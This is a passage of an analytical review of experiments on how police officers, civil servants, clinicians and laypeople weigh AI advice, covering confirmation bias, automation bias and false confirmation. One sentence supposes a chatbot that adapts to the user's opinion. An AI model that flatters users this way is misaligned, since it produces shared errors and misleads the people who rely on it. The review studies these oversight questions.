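Overall, congruent advice scored 0.38 points higher than incongruent advice (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), about a third of a standard deviation. Officers tended to trust both kinds, since incongruent advice still averaged almost 4.9, well above the midpoint of 4. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

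The gap may be small because the labels "congruent" and "incongruent" were rough. They came from interviews with other officers, and nobody recorded what each participant would have chosen alone. When participants rated how well the advice fitted their own judgment, their ratings for congruent and incongruent advice differed by only about one point out of seven. Some officers must have agreed with "incongruent" advice, so the effect of real disagreement could be larger than 0.38.

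The gap in trust in the advice may also overstate the effect of congruence. When the AI gave no reason, officers in the congruent group reported more general trust in technology than those in the incongruent group (5.60 against 5.03). Selten and colleagues suggest that congruent advice may have raised this general trust. But if the officers in the congruent group were more trusting to begin with, part of the gap is due to chance differences between the groups. When the AI did give a reason, the two groups trusted technology about equally, and the gap in trust in the advice was only 0.27.

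### From trust to action

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers both trust and follow advice that matches what they already believe, but their evidence about following is indirect. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. However, the study did not randomise trust, so this correlation could arise because an officer who had already decided on the motorway would both go there and approve of advice to go there.

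The link is also weak. The study's logistic regression, in its simpler version, is

log(odds of following) = −0.905 + 0.243 × trust.

This gives a 57% chance of following the advice at the average trust for incongruent advice (4.87) and 59% at the average for congruent advice (5.25), so the extra trust is associated with about two percentage points more compliance. The total effect of congruence on compliance may be far larger, since officers can go to the motorway for their own reasons, but Selten and colleagues do not report how often officers followed each kind of advice.

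The regression implies that the officers followed about 58% of the recommendations. If they had ignored the AI and 70% had chosen the location that fitted police experience, their choices would have matched 70% of the congruent recommendations and 30% of the incongruent ones, or about 48% of the total. The higher figure of 58% suggests that the advice changed some decisions. A fifth group of officers chose without AI advice, and comparing them with the rest would show which kind of advice changed their decisions. The researchers left this group out because it didn't bear on their preregistered hypotheses.

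What people say about their trust in algorithms is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) asked 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law to forecast whether defendants would commit another felony within two years. The participants then saw a forecast from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their own. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, while another wrote that algorithms are good but gave the advice no weight.

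### One-sentence explanations

Giving a reason raised the Dutch officers' trust by 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.40. Selten and colleagues infer that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation, but their data don't establish this. The interval includes effects as large as the one they found for congruence, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

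Trust in incongruent advice was 0.25 points higher when the advice came with an explanation, while trust in congruent advice was unchanged, so the gap between the two was half as large. This pattern was not statistically significant either, so it may be due to chance, but it hardly supports the claim that explanations cannot overcome an officer's intuition.

The reasons also gave little information. In the stabbing scenario, the reason for the incongruent location was that many escape routes met there, which an experienced officer would have known from the map.

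*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanation raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

### Bias or expertise?

Selten and colleagues interpret the trust gap as confirmation bias. But their scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether officers placed too much trust in advice that matched their own judgment. An officer who knows that cash-machine robbers use the motorway has evidence for A. If the AI recommends B, she has some reason to think it has missed something. Agreement can also be evidence that a source is reliable.

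The trust scale makes the problem worse because one of its questions was whether the AI "gave a correct recommendation". Someone who thinks A is the right place can hardly give the same answer for advice to go to B as for advice to go to A, so part of the measured gap in trust is disagreement about where to go.

A test for confirmation bias would need cases with known outcomes, such as past pursuits in which the police later learned the suspects' route, and a system whose record the officers had seen. Officers would show the bias if they still rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgment more often than the system's record justified. The same cases would help to test for automation bias, which Selten and colleagues consider less of a risk for police officers than for pilots or doctors. They acknowledge that automation bias mainly appears where people have long worked with very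 reliable systems, and the officers in this study had never used the system before.

### The same advice from an algorithm or an expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing algorithmic advice with human advice. In their first experiment, 605 participants made a hypothetical decision about the employment of school teachers. They saw a prediction about the teachers along with other information that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and an equivalent one came from human experts for others. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often, but the experiment found no significant difference.

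This comparison can detect extra deference to algorithms but not excessive deference to advice in general. If 60% of participants followed a bad prediction whichever source it came from, the difference between sources would be zero, but most decisions would still be wrong. Sánchez's review describes the same pattern among doctors.

Kennedy and colleagues did find that participants gave an algorithm's forecast about 6% more weight than the same forecast from a judge. But they told participants that the algorithm was based on thousands of past cases and that the judge had more than ten years of experience, and a reasonable person could prefer the algorithm's larger record. Participants also did not defer blindly to the algorithm, since 79% gave whatever advice they saw less than half the weight in their final forecast.

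### Advice that matches a stereotype

In their second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the ethnic background of the teacher who received the unfavourable prediction. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype, such as when the unfavourable prediction was about a teacher from an ethnic minority. They call this "selective adherence". It was about as strong when the advice came from human experts as when it came from the algorithm, so the algorithm did not create the problem. But an algorithm can supply such advice on a much larger scale and make it look objective.

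Selective adherence could arise in two ways. Participants may have given the prediction more weight when it was about a minority teacher. Or they may have been more willing to dismiss that teacher regardless of the prediction. Their choices would then match the advice more often even if the advice influenced decisions about all teachers equally. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what people would decide about the same teachers without advice. Both are discrimination, but only the first is a bias in how people use advice and would go away if the school stopped using predictions.

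### Why civil servants showed no such pattern

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. As before, participants followed the algorithm and the human experts at similar rates, but this time Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence.

The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and an algorithm that helped select claims for checking had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms.

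That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in timing and participants. Civil servants might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without a scandal, because they have more practice in applying rules impartially. They might also have recognised a question about ethnicity and given the answer they knew to be proper. In that case, the scandal changed their survey answers but perhaps not how they would handle a real file. The second experiment may also have overstated the effect, since the third had more participants and should have had a better chance of finding an effect of the same size.

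General distrust of algorithms is a weaker explanation, because the civil servants followed the algorithm no less than they followed the human experts. Selten and colleagues also found fairly high trust in the AI among the police officers they surveyed in May and early June 2021, only months after the government fell. Their result doesn't contradict Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's account, because a heightened awareness of discrimination would have had little bearing on the officers' choice between two roads.

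Testing civil servants and members of the public at the same time would separate the effect of the job from the effect of the scandal. Repeating the experiment years later would show whether any new caution had lasted.

### Catching errors and rejecting corrections

If people do favour advice that matches their beliefs, their supervision of an AI system protects against only some of its errors. An officer who accepts only such advice faces four possible situations when choosing between two options.

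| | Officer's first judgment is right | Officer's first judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | Accepts good advice | Accepts bad advice (false confirmation) |
| AI disagrees | Rejects bad advice | Rejects good advice |

Such an officer makes the same decisions she would have made alone, so the AI can neither mislead nor correct her. It can still do harm by making her more confident and giving her an apparently objective justification.

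Whether officers catch an AI's errors depends on where the errors come from. If a faulty map sends patrols to an empty industrial estate, officers will probably notice. If developers train the system on records of past arrests, and the police have arrested too many people in one neighbourhood, it may recommend that neighbourhood for the same reason officers already suspect it, and they may miss the error. Correcting the training data might not help, because officers might reject better recommendations that contradict their beliefs.

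Police forces often present human judgment as the safeguard. University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026) describes a commitment by Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. The article calls this a step in the right direction but warns that it can backfire if officers treat the AI's recommendations as objective truth. The Dutch results raise a different worry, that officers who avoid this mistake may still be most sceptical of a recommendation when it contradicts a prejudice.

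### Does a fair system correct prejudice?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) compared a fair system with a biased one, which neither the police study nor the teacher experiments did. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a mental arithmetic test or decided how much of an investment to pay back. The professionals' earnings depended on how the people they chose had performed.

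Some professionals decided alone. Some had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and others had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told each group which kind of system it had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead to discrimination. The professionals followed the two systems equally often.

Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality. They had rated nationality as more important than gender, which may be why their views on it were harder to shift.

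Fair advice can therefore change discriminatory decisions, at least when the underlying preference is mild, so the pessimistic reading of the Dutch police study goes too far. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the same experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The generic AI's effect on women supports that conclusion, because its users could have overruled it and had been told why they might need to.

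Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices to the same degree whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Participants seem to have considered the advice alongside their preferences, rather than using their preferences to decide which advice to accept.

People can follow advice that matches their preferences more often than advice that doesn't, even when both kinds influence them equally. Suppose a manager choosing between evenly matched German and Italian applicants picks the German 60% of the time, and a recommendation shifts that rate by five percentage points in either direction. The manager will follow 65% of recommendations to choose the German and 45% of recommendations to choose the Italian, a difference of 20 points. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the generic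 AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and a constant influence would be enough to produce that result.

The advice also had little influence. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, but this result may overstate the AI's accuracy because the researchers trained and tested it on the same applicants.

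### Accountability and working conditions

One possible remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up study, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, that repeats their earlier experiment and randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide. The Tennessee referral system, by contrast, asked doctors for a reason only when they objected. A rule like that would not reduce selective adherence, because a school official who accepted a prediction that matched a stereotype would never have to explain why.

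All the Dutch experiments used invented cases in an online survey. Participants had no colleagues to consult, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Selten and colleagues point out that officers often work in small teams and have to decide quickly, which could increase their reliance on the AI or on their own habits.

Workplace rules also affect whether officers follow advice. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison by Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels of similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from the recommendations. German officers might therefore follow advice they distrust, and Dutch officers might ignore advice they rated highly in a survey.

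## Clinicians and patients whose first diagnosis the AI confirms

Medical experiments can record people's diagnoses before and after they see the AI's. The Dutch police study did not record where each officer would have gone without the AI, and its scenarios had no right answer. In two medical experiments that recorded both diagnoses, people almost never changed their diagnosis after the AI agreed with it. After the AI disagreed, they changed it about 30% of the time in one experiment and 46% in the other.

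The researchers in both cases saw signs of confirmation bias. The pattern can do harm when the person and the AI have made the same mistake (false confirmation). But whether it is a bias depends on how strongly the AI's agreement indicates that the diagnosis is correct.

### What an AI's agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 70% of the time, an AI gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so they agree in 62% of cases. When they agree, the diagnosis is right 56 / 62, or about 90%, of the time. The doctor is therefore right to become much more confident when this AI agrees.

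If both accuracy rates stay the same but the doctor and the AI are wrong together in 15% of cases, the doctor alone is right in only 5%, because the AI is wrong in 20%. Both are right in 65%. A shared diagnosis is then right 65 / 80, or 81%, of the time, barely more than the AI's overall accuracy of 80%.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
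| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 |
| Shared diagnosis is right | 56 / 62 = 90% | 65 / 80 = 81% |
| AI is right when they disagree | 24 / 38 = 63% | 15 / 20 = 75% |

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor should usually switch, since the AI is right 63% of the time if their errors are independent and 75% of the time if their errors overlap. Overlap also makes agreement weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

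A doctor and an AI can make the same error because both rely on the same blurred image, or because developers trained the AI on the diagnoses of doctors with the same blind spots. A chatbot that adapts to the user's opinion would make shared errors more common.

Confirmation bias is easier to identify using odds. The doctor starts with odds of 7 to 3 that her diagnosis is right. If her errors and the AI's are independent, the AI's agreement should multiply those odds by four, giving 28 to 3 (90%), and its disagreement should divide them by four, giving 7 to 12 (37%). If their errors overlap, agreement should multiply the odds by less than two, while disagreement should divide them by seven. A doctor with confirmation bias raises her odds too much when the AI agrees, or lowers them too little when it disagrees.

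If the AI is better than chance and its errors are independent of the doctor's, its agreement makes the first diagnosis more likely to be correct. An unbiased doctor then has no reason to switch, so switching more often after disagreement is not evidence of bias.

### Mental-health triage

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students a written case and asked for a preliminary diagnosis. A mock AI system then gave its own assessment and a triage recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and said they were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

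Selten and colleagues found the same pattern among police officers, but this study improves on theirs because participants committed to a diagnosis first. Neither study shows whether the difference in acceptance was larger than the accuracy of the participants and the AI justified.

Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. That is reasonable if the expertise is real. When a clinician who is right 90% of the time disagrees with an independent AI that is right 80% of the time, she should usually keep her own diagnosis. A clinician who is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time will also keep hers, and in these disagreements she will usually be wrong. Bashkirova and Krpan measured claimed expertise, which doesn't distinguish between these two clinicians.

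Psychologists also look for confirmation when no AI is involved. In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*, they ranked four possible diagnoses, then chose between a piece of information that would support their top-ranked diagnosis and one that would count against it. In the first experiment, 92% chose the supporting piece. In the second, 131 psychologists with an average of 21 years' experience made the choice three times in a row, and the share choosing the supporting piece fell from 90% to 84% and then 77%.

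Klayman and Ha argued that looking where one expects a "yes" can be a good strategy, so these figures don't prove that the psychologists reasoned badly. The figures do suggest a use for AI advice, because clinicians receive it whether or not they would have looked for it. It could interrupt a one-sided search when it contradicts the clinician, but it gives the clinician another reason to stop searching when it agrees.

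### Ear infections in Sweden

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded right and wrong answers, so the doctors can be compared with the benchmark. Eleven doctors from three Swedish hospitals looked at seven risk factors, such as earlier infections and daycare, for each of ten young children and predicted whether the child would have recurrent ear infections. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. Rosenbacke told them that the AI had been validated and met national guidelines, but had set it up to be right for only six of the ten children.

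| First prediction | Number | Changed after seeing the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 35 | 0 |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 31 | 9 |
| Only the doctor right | 20 | 6 |

The doctors kept all 59 predictions that the AI had confirmed. One of them explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct." Only 35 of the 59 (59%) were correct. If doctors are right half the time, an AI is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, they should be correct in 60% of the cases where they agree. Even though the errors were close to independent, the agreement was weak evidence because neither the doctors nor the AI were very accurate.

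Keeping those 59 predictions was still better than reversing them all, which would have corrected 24 errors and made 35 new ones.

The doctors lost more by resisting the AI when it disagreed with them. The AI was right in 31 of the 51 cases where they disagreed, but the doctors switched in only 15. Switching every time would have raised their correct predictions from 55 to 66 out of 110, but they reached only 58. Considering what Rosenbacke had told them about the AI, they seem to have given its disagreement too little weight.

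Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would a general tendency to discount advice, like that of the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied. To tell the two apart, Rosenbacke would have needed to measure how much weight the doctors gave to the AI's agreement. A yes-or-no prediction that stays the same can't show this, but confidence ratings before and after the AI's answer would have helped. The doctors had also ranked the risk factors by importance before they started, which Rosenbacke thinks may have made them less willing to change their predictions.

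In a final step, the doctors saw how much weight the AI gave to each risk factor. This led them to correct nine more errors and abandon four more correct predictions, bringing their accuracy to 57%. Only one doctor changed predictions that the AI had confirmed, improving one and making the other worse.

### How many errors were false confirmations?

Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of all the errors to false confirmation, but the counts suggest a smaller share. The doctors finished with 47 wrong predictions, and in 23 (49%), they and the AI had both been wrong from the start. In another six, doctors had abandoned a correct prediction on the AI's advice. Including these raises the share to 62%, but they are better described as commission errors.

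The AI also didn't cause the 23 errors, since the doctors had made them before seeing its answer, but it may have stopped them from reconsidering. To measure that, Rosenbacke would have needed a group of doctors who reconsidered their predictions without AI advice. If that group had also kept nearly all its errors, the AI's agreement would have made little difference to the predictions.

All 24 of the original false confirmations involved the four children for whom the AI was wrong, and nine involved a single child. A different choice of children could easily have made the number much higher or lower.

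### Melanoma and the cost of distrust

Rosenbacke also reanalysed a larger German experiment, in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer. The clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7% of cases. Rosenbacke gives the rate of false confirmation as 6.7% in one place and 9% in another. The higher figure may include clinicians who switched to a wrong diagnosis because of the AI, as the equivalent Swedish figure does.

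When the clinician and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, it was right about 89% of the time with the lower rate and about 86% with the higher rate. Clinicians in the German experiment were therefore mostly justified in feeling more confident when the AI agreed with them, whereas the same reaction was poorly founded in the Swedish experiment.

More distrust may not have helped. For each diagnosis, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI's explained advice from 1 to 10. When they and the AI were both wrong, they changed their diagnosis 50% of the time if their trust was below 4, and only 2.3% of the time if it was above 8. When both were right, they changed it 40.5% of the time with low trust and 0.6% with high trust. The low-trust changes therefore did more harm than good unless the shared diagnosis was wrong in at least 45% of the low-trust cases. This is possible because those cases were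 harder, but the clinicians were evidently poor at telling whether the AI had confirmed a right or a wrong diagnosis.

Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), reports a similar pattern in 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, who revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed with them, largely regardless of whether they or the AI was right. This is understandable because a dermatologist who could already tell when the AI was right would have little need for it.

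In the German experiment, the best clinicians' accuracy fell from 87% without AI to 82% with explained AI advice. They may have deferred too often, since people who are right 87% of the time should usually trust their own judgment over that of an AI that is right 81% of the time. But part of the drop is probably a statistical artefact, because some of the clinicians with the highest unaided scores will have been lucky in that round, and their scores would have fallen anyway.

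### When a second opinion agrees

Hospitals could use AI in place of a second doctor. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel propose calling in another human only when the AI's opinion differs substantially from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand object that agreement needs checking too, since the doctor and the AI can both be wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues share that concern in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, their response to the proposal.

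Kempt and Nagel's rule would miss more errors if the hypothetical doctor and AI tended to be wrong on the same cases. For a pair with independent errors, the rule would send 38 of every 100 cases to another human and let six errors through unchecked. For a pair with overlapping errors, it would send only 20 cases and let 15 errors through. A hospital manager who looked only at the number of disagreements would think the second pair was working better, because the doctor and AI agreed more often and the hospital needed fewer second opinions.

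A hospital could estimate how much the clinician's and the AI's errors overlap by sending another doctor a random sample of cases where the two agreed. In the example, that doctor should find errors in about one in ten of these cases if the errors are independent, and in nearly one in five if they overlap. The doctor would need to diagnose the cases without seeing the earlier diagnoses, and might still make the same mistakes.

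### Pathologists counting tumour cells

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for false confirmation in numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts, about half with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with help from an AI. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

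The researchers selected cases in which the expert's first and final estimates both erred in the same direction as the AI's, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, experts who started closer to the AI's estimate also finished closer to it. For each extra percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

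That result can occur without any preference for agreement. Suppose an expert gives the AI's advice the same weight every time, always moving 39% of the way towards its estimate. If her first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 50%, she moves to about 44%, which is six points away from the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 80%, she moves to about 56%, which is 24 points away.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and estimated the weights separately for close and distant advice, again using only cases where the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the advice.

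| | AI within 15 points of first estimate (78 cases) | AI more than 15 points away (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave congruent advice more weight than incongruent advice, which is the right kind of evidence, but the way the researchers selected cases could have created much of the difference. When the AI's advice was correct but far from the first estimate, an expert who adopted it ended up correct, and her case dropped out of the analysis. The remaining distant cases therefore included too many experts who had ignored the AI. This didn't happen with close advice, because the researchers kept only the close cases in which the AI was wrong, so experts who copied it stayed in the analysis.

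It is also hard to separate the weight an expert gives the AI from the weight she gives her own first estimate when the two estimates are close. If she first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 45% and her final answer is 44%, she may have followed the AI, or she may have looked again and seen slightly more tumour cells. No group made a second estimate without AI, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed over the two weeks without it.

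Even a real difference in weights could be sensible. This AI made large errors on many images, so an estimate 40 points from the expert's own was a sign that it had failed. The experts could also display coloured dots showing which cells the AI had counted as tumour, so they may sometimes have seen the mistake.

Under the benchmark, confidence should also be higher after congruent advice, though not necessarily by as much as it was. The higher confidence was misplaced here only because the researchers had picked cases where everyone was wrong. Testing whether the experts were overconfident in general would require including all the cases in which the AI agreed and the expert was right.

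Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later analysed all the estimates and found, in *Stuck on Suggestions*, that the experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own first estimate. The researchers note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. So overall, these pathologists did not discount the AI heavily, unlike the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, although the more experienced pathologists relied on it less.

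### Why time pressure weakened the effect

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the screen blurred the image after three-quarters of that time. With the countdown, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, and the link between the starting gap and the final gap (0.61 overall) fell from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias instead, because people in a hurry often fall back on what they already believe.

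The researchers suggest that automation bias became dominant. With little time to use their own judgment, the experts accepted more of the AI's advice, whether or not it matched their first estimate.

Arithmetic also connects the two changes. An expert who moves a share *w* of the way towards the AI's estimate leaves a share 1 − *w* of the original gap, so a figure of 0.65 means moving 35% of the way and 0.56 means moving 44%. If the first estimate is 40 points from the AI's, the final gap is 26 points at 0.65 and about 22 at 0.56. If it is ten points away, the final gaps are 6.5 and 5.6 points. Greater reliance on all advice, close or distant, therefore makes the final gap depend less on where the expert started, and the "weaker confirmation effect" may be the same greater reliance measured another way. The researchers also estimated the two figures separately instead of testing the difference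 between them, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be rational. When the experts worked without AI, a countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, but the AI's estimates were the same with or without the countdown. If the hypothetical doctor's accuracy fell from 70% to 60% in a rush and the AI's stayed at 80%, the AI would be right in 73% of their disagreements instead of 63%, so she should defer to it more often.

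### Correct estimates that the AI overturned

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same experiment to count the opposite error, in which the AI misleads an expert who was initially right. The study treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right adopted the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, the AI led an expert to correct an error.

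By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Both can happen because moving an estimate from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% reduces the average error but doesn't change the decision about testing, while moving one from 27% to 23% may change it.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The share must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert's first estimate was correct. But an expert who first said 26% might have said 24% two weeks later without any advice, so the AI may not have caused all 38 errors.

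Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the errors made with the countdown were larger, averaging 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4, which fits the experts' greater reliance on the AI when they were rushed.

### Members of the public diagnosing from symptoms

Patients usually have less knowledge with which to question a symptom checker. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people, most of them under 35, to read eight short descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses for each. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and then chose and rated again. The recommendation confirmed their choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, for a total of 648 trials.

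| | AI confirmed the choice | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the effect would be stronger with a human-like voice than with a machine-like one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but it made no detectable difference to their diagnoses, confidence or speed.

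Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI alone could explain the switching. Their argument for confirmation bias rests mainly on confidence, which rose by almost a point after agreement but barely fell after disagreement. They argue that confidence would have fallen about as much as it rose if people had been equally sensitive to both.

This would be true if participants had rated their confidence in their original diagnosis throughout, but they rated whichever diagnosis they ended up with, and those who came to doubt the original could switch to one that seemed more likely. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, with independent errors spread evenly over the two wrong options. They agree on the right answer in 45% of cases and on a wrong one in 5%, so a shared diagnosis is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 60% of the time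 and the participant 30%. An unbiased participant's confidence would therefore rise from 60% to 90% after agreement. After disagreement, she would switch to the AI's diagnosis and be 60% confident in it, the same as she was in her original one.

The participants who switched behaved roughly like this, since their confidence rose by 0.24 points. Those who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it offer more promising evidence of bias, because their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. In the example, it should have fallen by half, from 60% to 30%.

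People would be most likely to keep a diagnosis after the AI disagreed if they found its reasons unconvincing, and unconvincing advice should change confidence only a little in either direction. The researchers compared these participants' small loss of confidence with the gain among everyone who kept a diagnosis after the AI agreed, including people who found it convincing. In a fairer test, participants would rate the reliability of each recommendation before learning whether it matched their choice. They would also rate their confidence in all three diagnoses afterwards, so that researchers could measure any loss of confidence in the original diagnosis even among participants who switched.

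The longer decision times after disagreement are also weak evidence, because someone whose choice the AI has contradicted has more to think about and more reason to check, since an error is more likely. Still, people who spend less than three seconds on a confirmed diagnosis are unlikely to find a mistake in it, so quick acceptance could let a false confirmation through.

The researchers in this experiment wrote the AI's recommendations in advance and chose at random whether each one would confirm or contradict the participant, regardless of the symptoms, so agreement was no evidence that a diagnosis was correct. Participants didn't know this, and every recommendation came with a plausible reason. Their extra confidence could therefore have come from sound reasoning based on a false belief about the AI's accuracy. A real patient could make the same mistake with an unreliable symptom checker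 and put off seeing a doctor.

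## Showing the AI's answer before, after or instead of the person's own judgment

Researchers who study false confirmation ask people for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. A hospital could likewise require doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, in the hope that they will rely less on the AI. Alternatively, its software could show evidence without a recommendation, or withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Several of these designs change how often people accept advice, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions.

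### Answering before or after the AI

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing the AI's answers before and after people made their own judgment, with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring at least 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then revealed the AI's and could revise theirs.

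Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who gave their own answer first. The gap looks small because most findings were absent from most images, and nearly everyone agreed in those cases. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

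The red triangle seems to explain much of the difference. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% for scores just below the 60% threshold to 48% for scores just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25% to 40%. They rarely revised their answers, so most of that smaller rise must come from the images themselves. As in Kentucky, the verdict affected decisions in addition to the score. This effect was almost absent for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

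Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI first and 90% for those who answered first. This is a blunt measure, since only 7% of the findings were present and answering "no" to everything would have scored 93%. The comparison is more informative for the findings on which experts seldom disagree:

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
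| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have somewhat reduced the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice, although with 19 radiologists both differences could be due to chance.

The order also affected when radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's answer at once asked for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The pattern reversed when the AI had flagged the same finding, with requests 1% of the time for those who saw its answer at once and 3% for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once took its advice more seriously. That is useful when it leads them to check a disagreement, but less useful when they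 rely on the AI's agreement instead of a colleague's check. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could have produced these differences.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first didn't take longer. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Other evidence on order is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with laypeople. One found a slight gain from predicting first, and the other found no difference. Order also made little difference in Pesapane's experiment with breast radiologists.

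### One's own answer as the new default

The eight radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted, compared with 30% and 46% in the two diagnosis experiments with doctors and members of the public. Asking people to commit first keeps the AI's answer from being the default, but their own answer then becomes the default, as it did once these radiologists had filled in the form.

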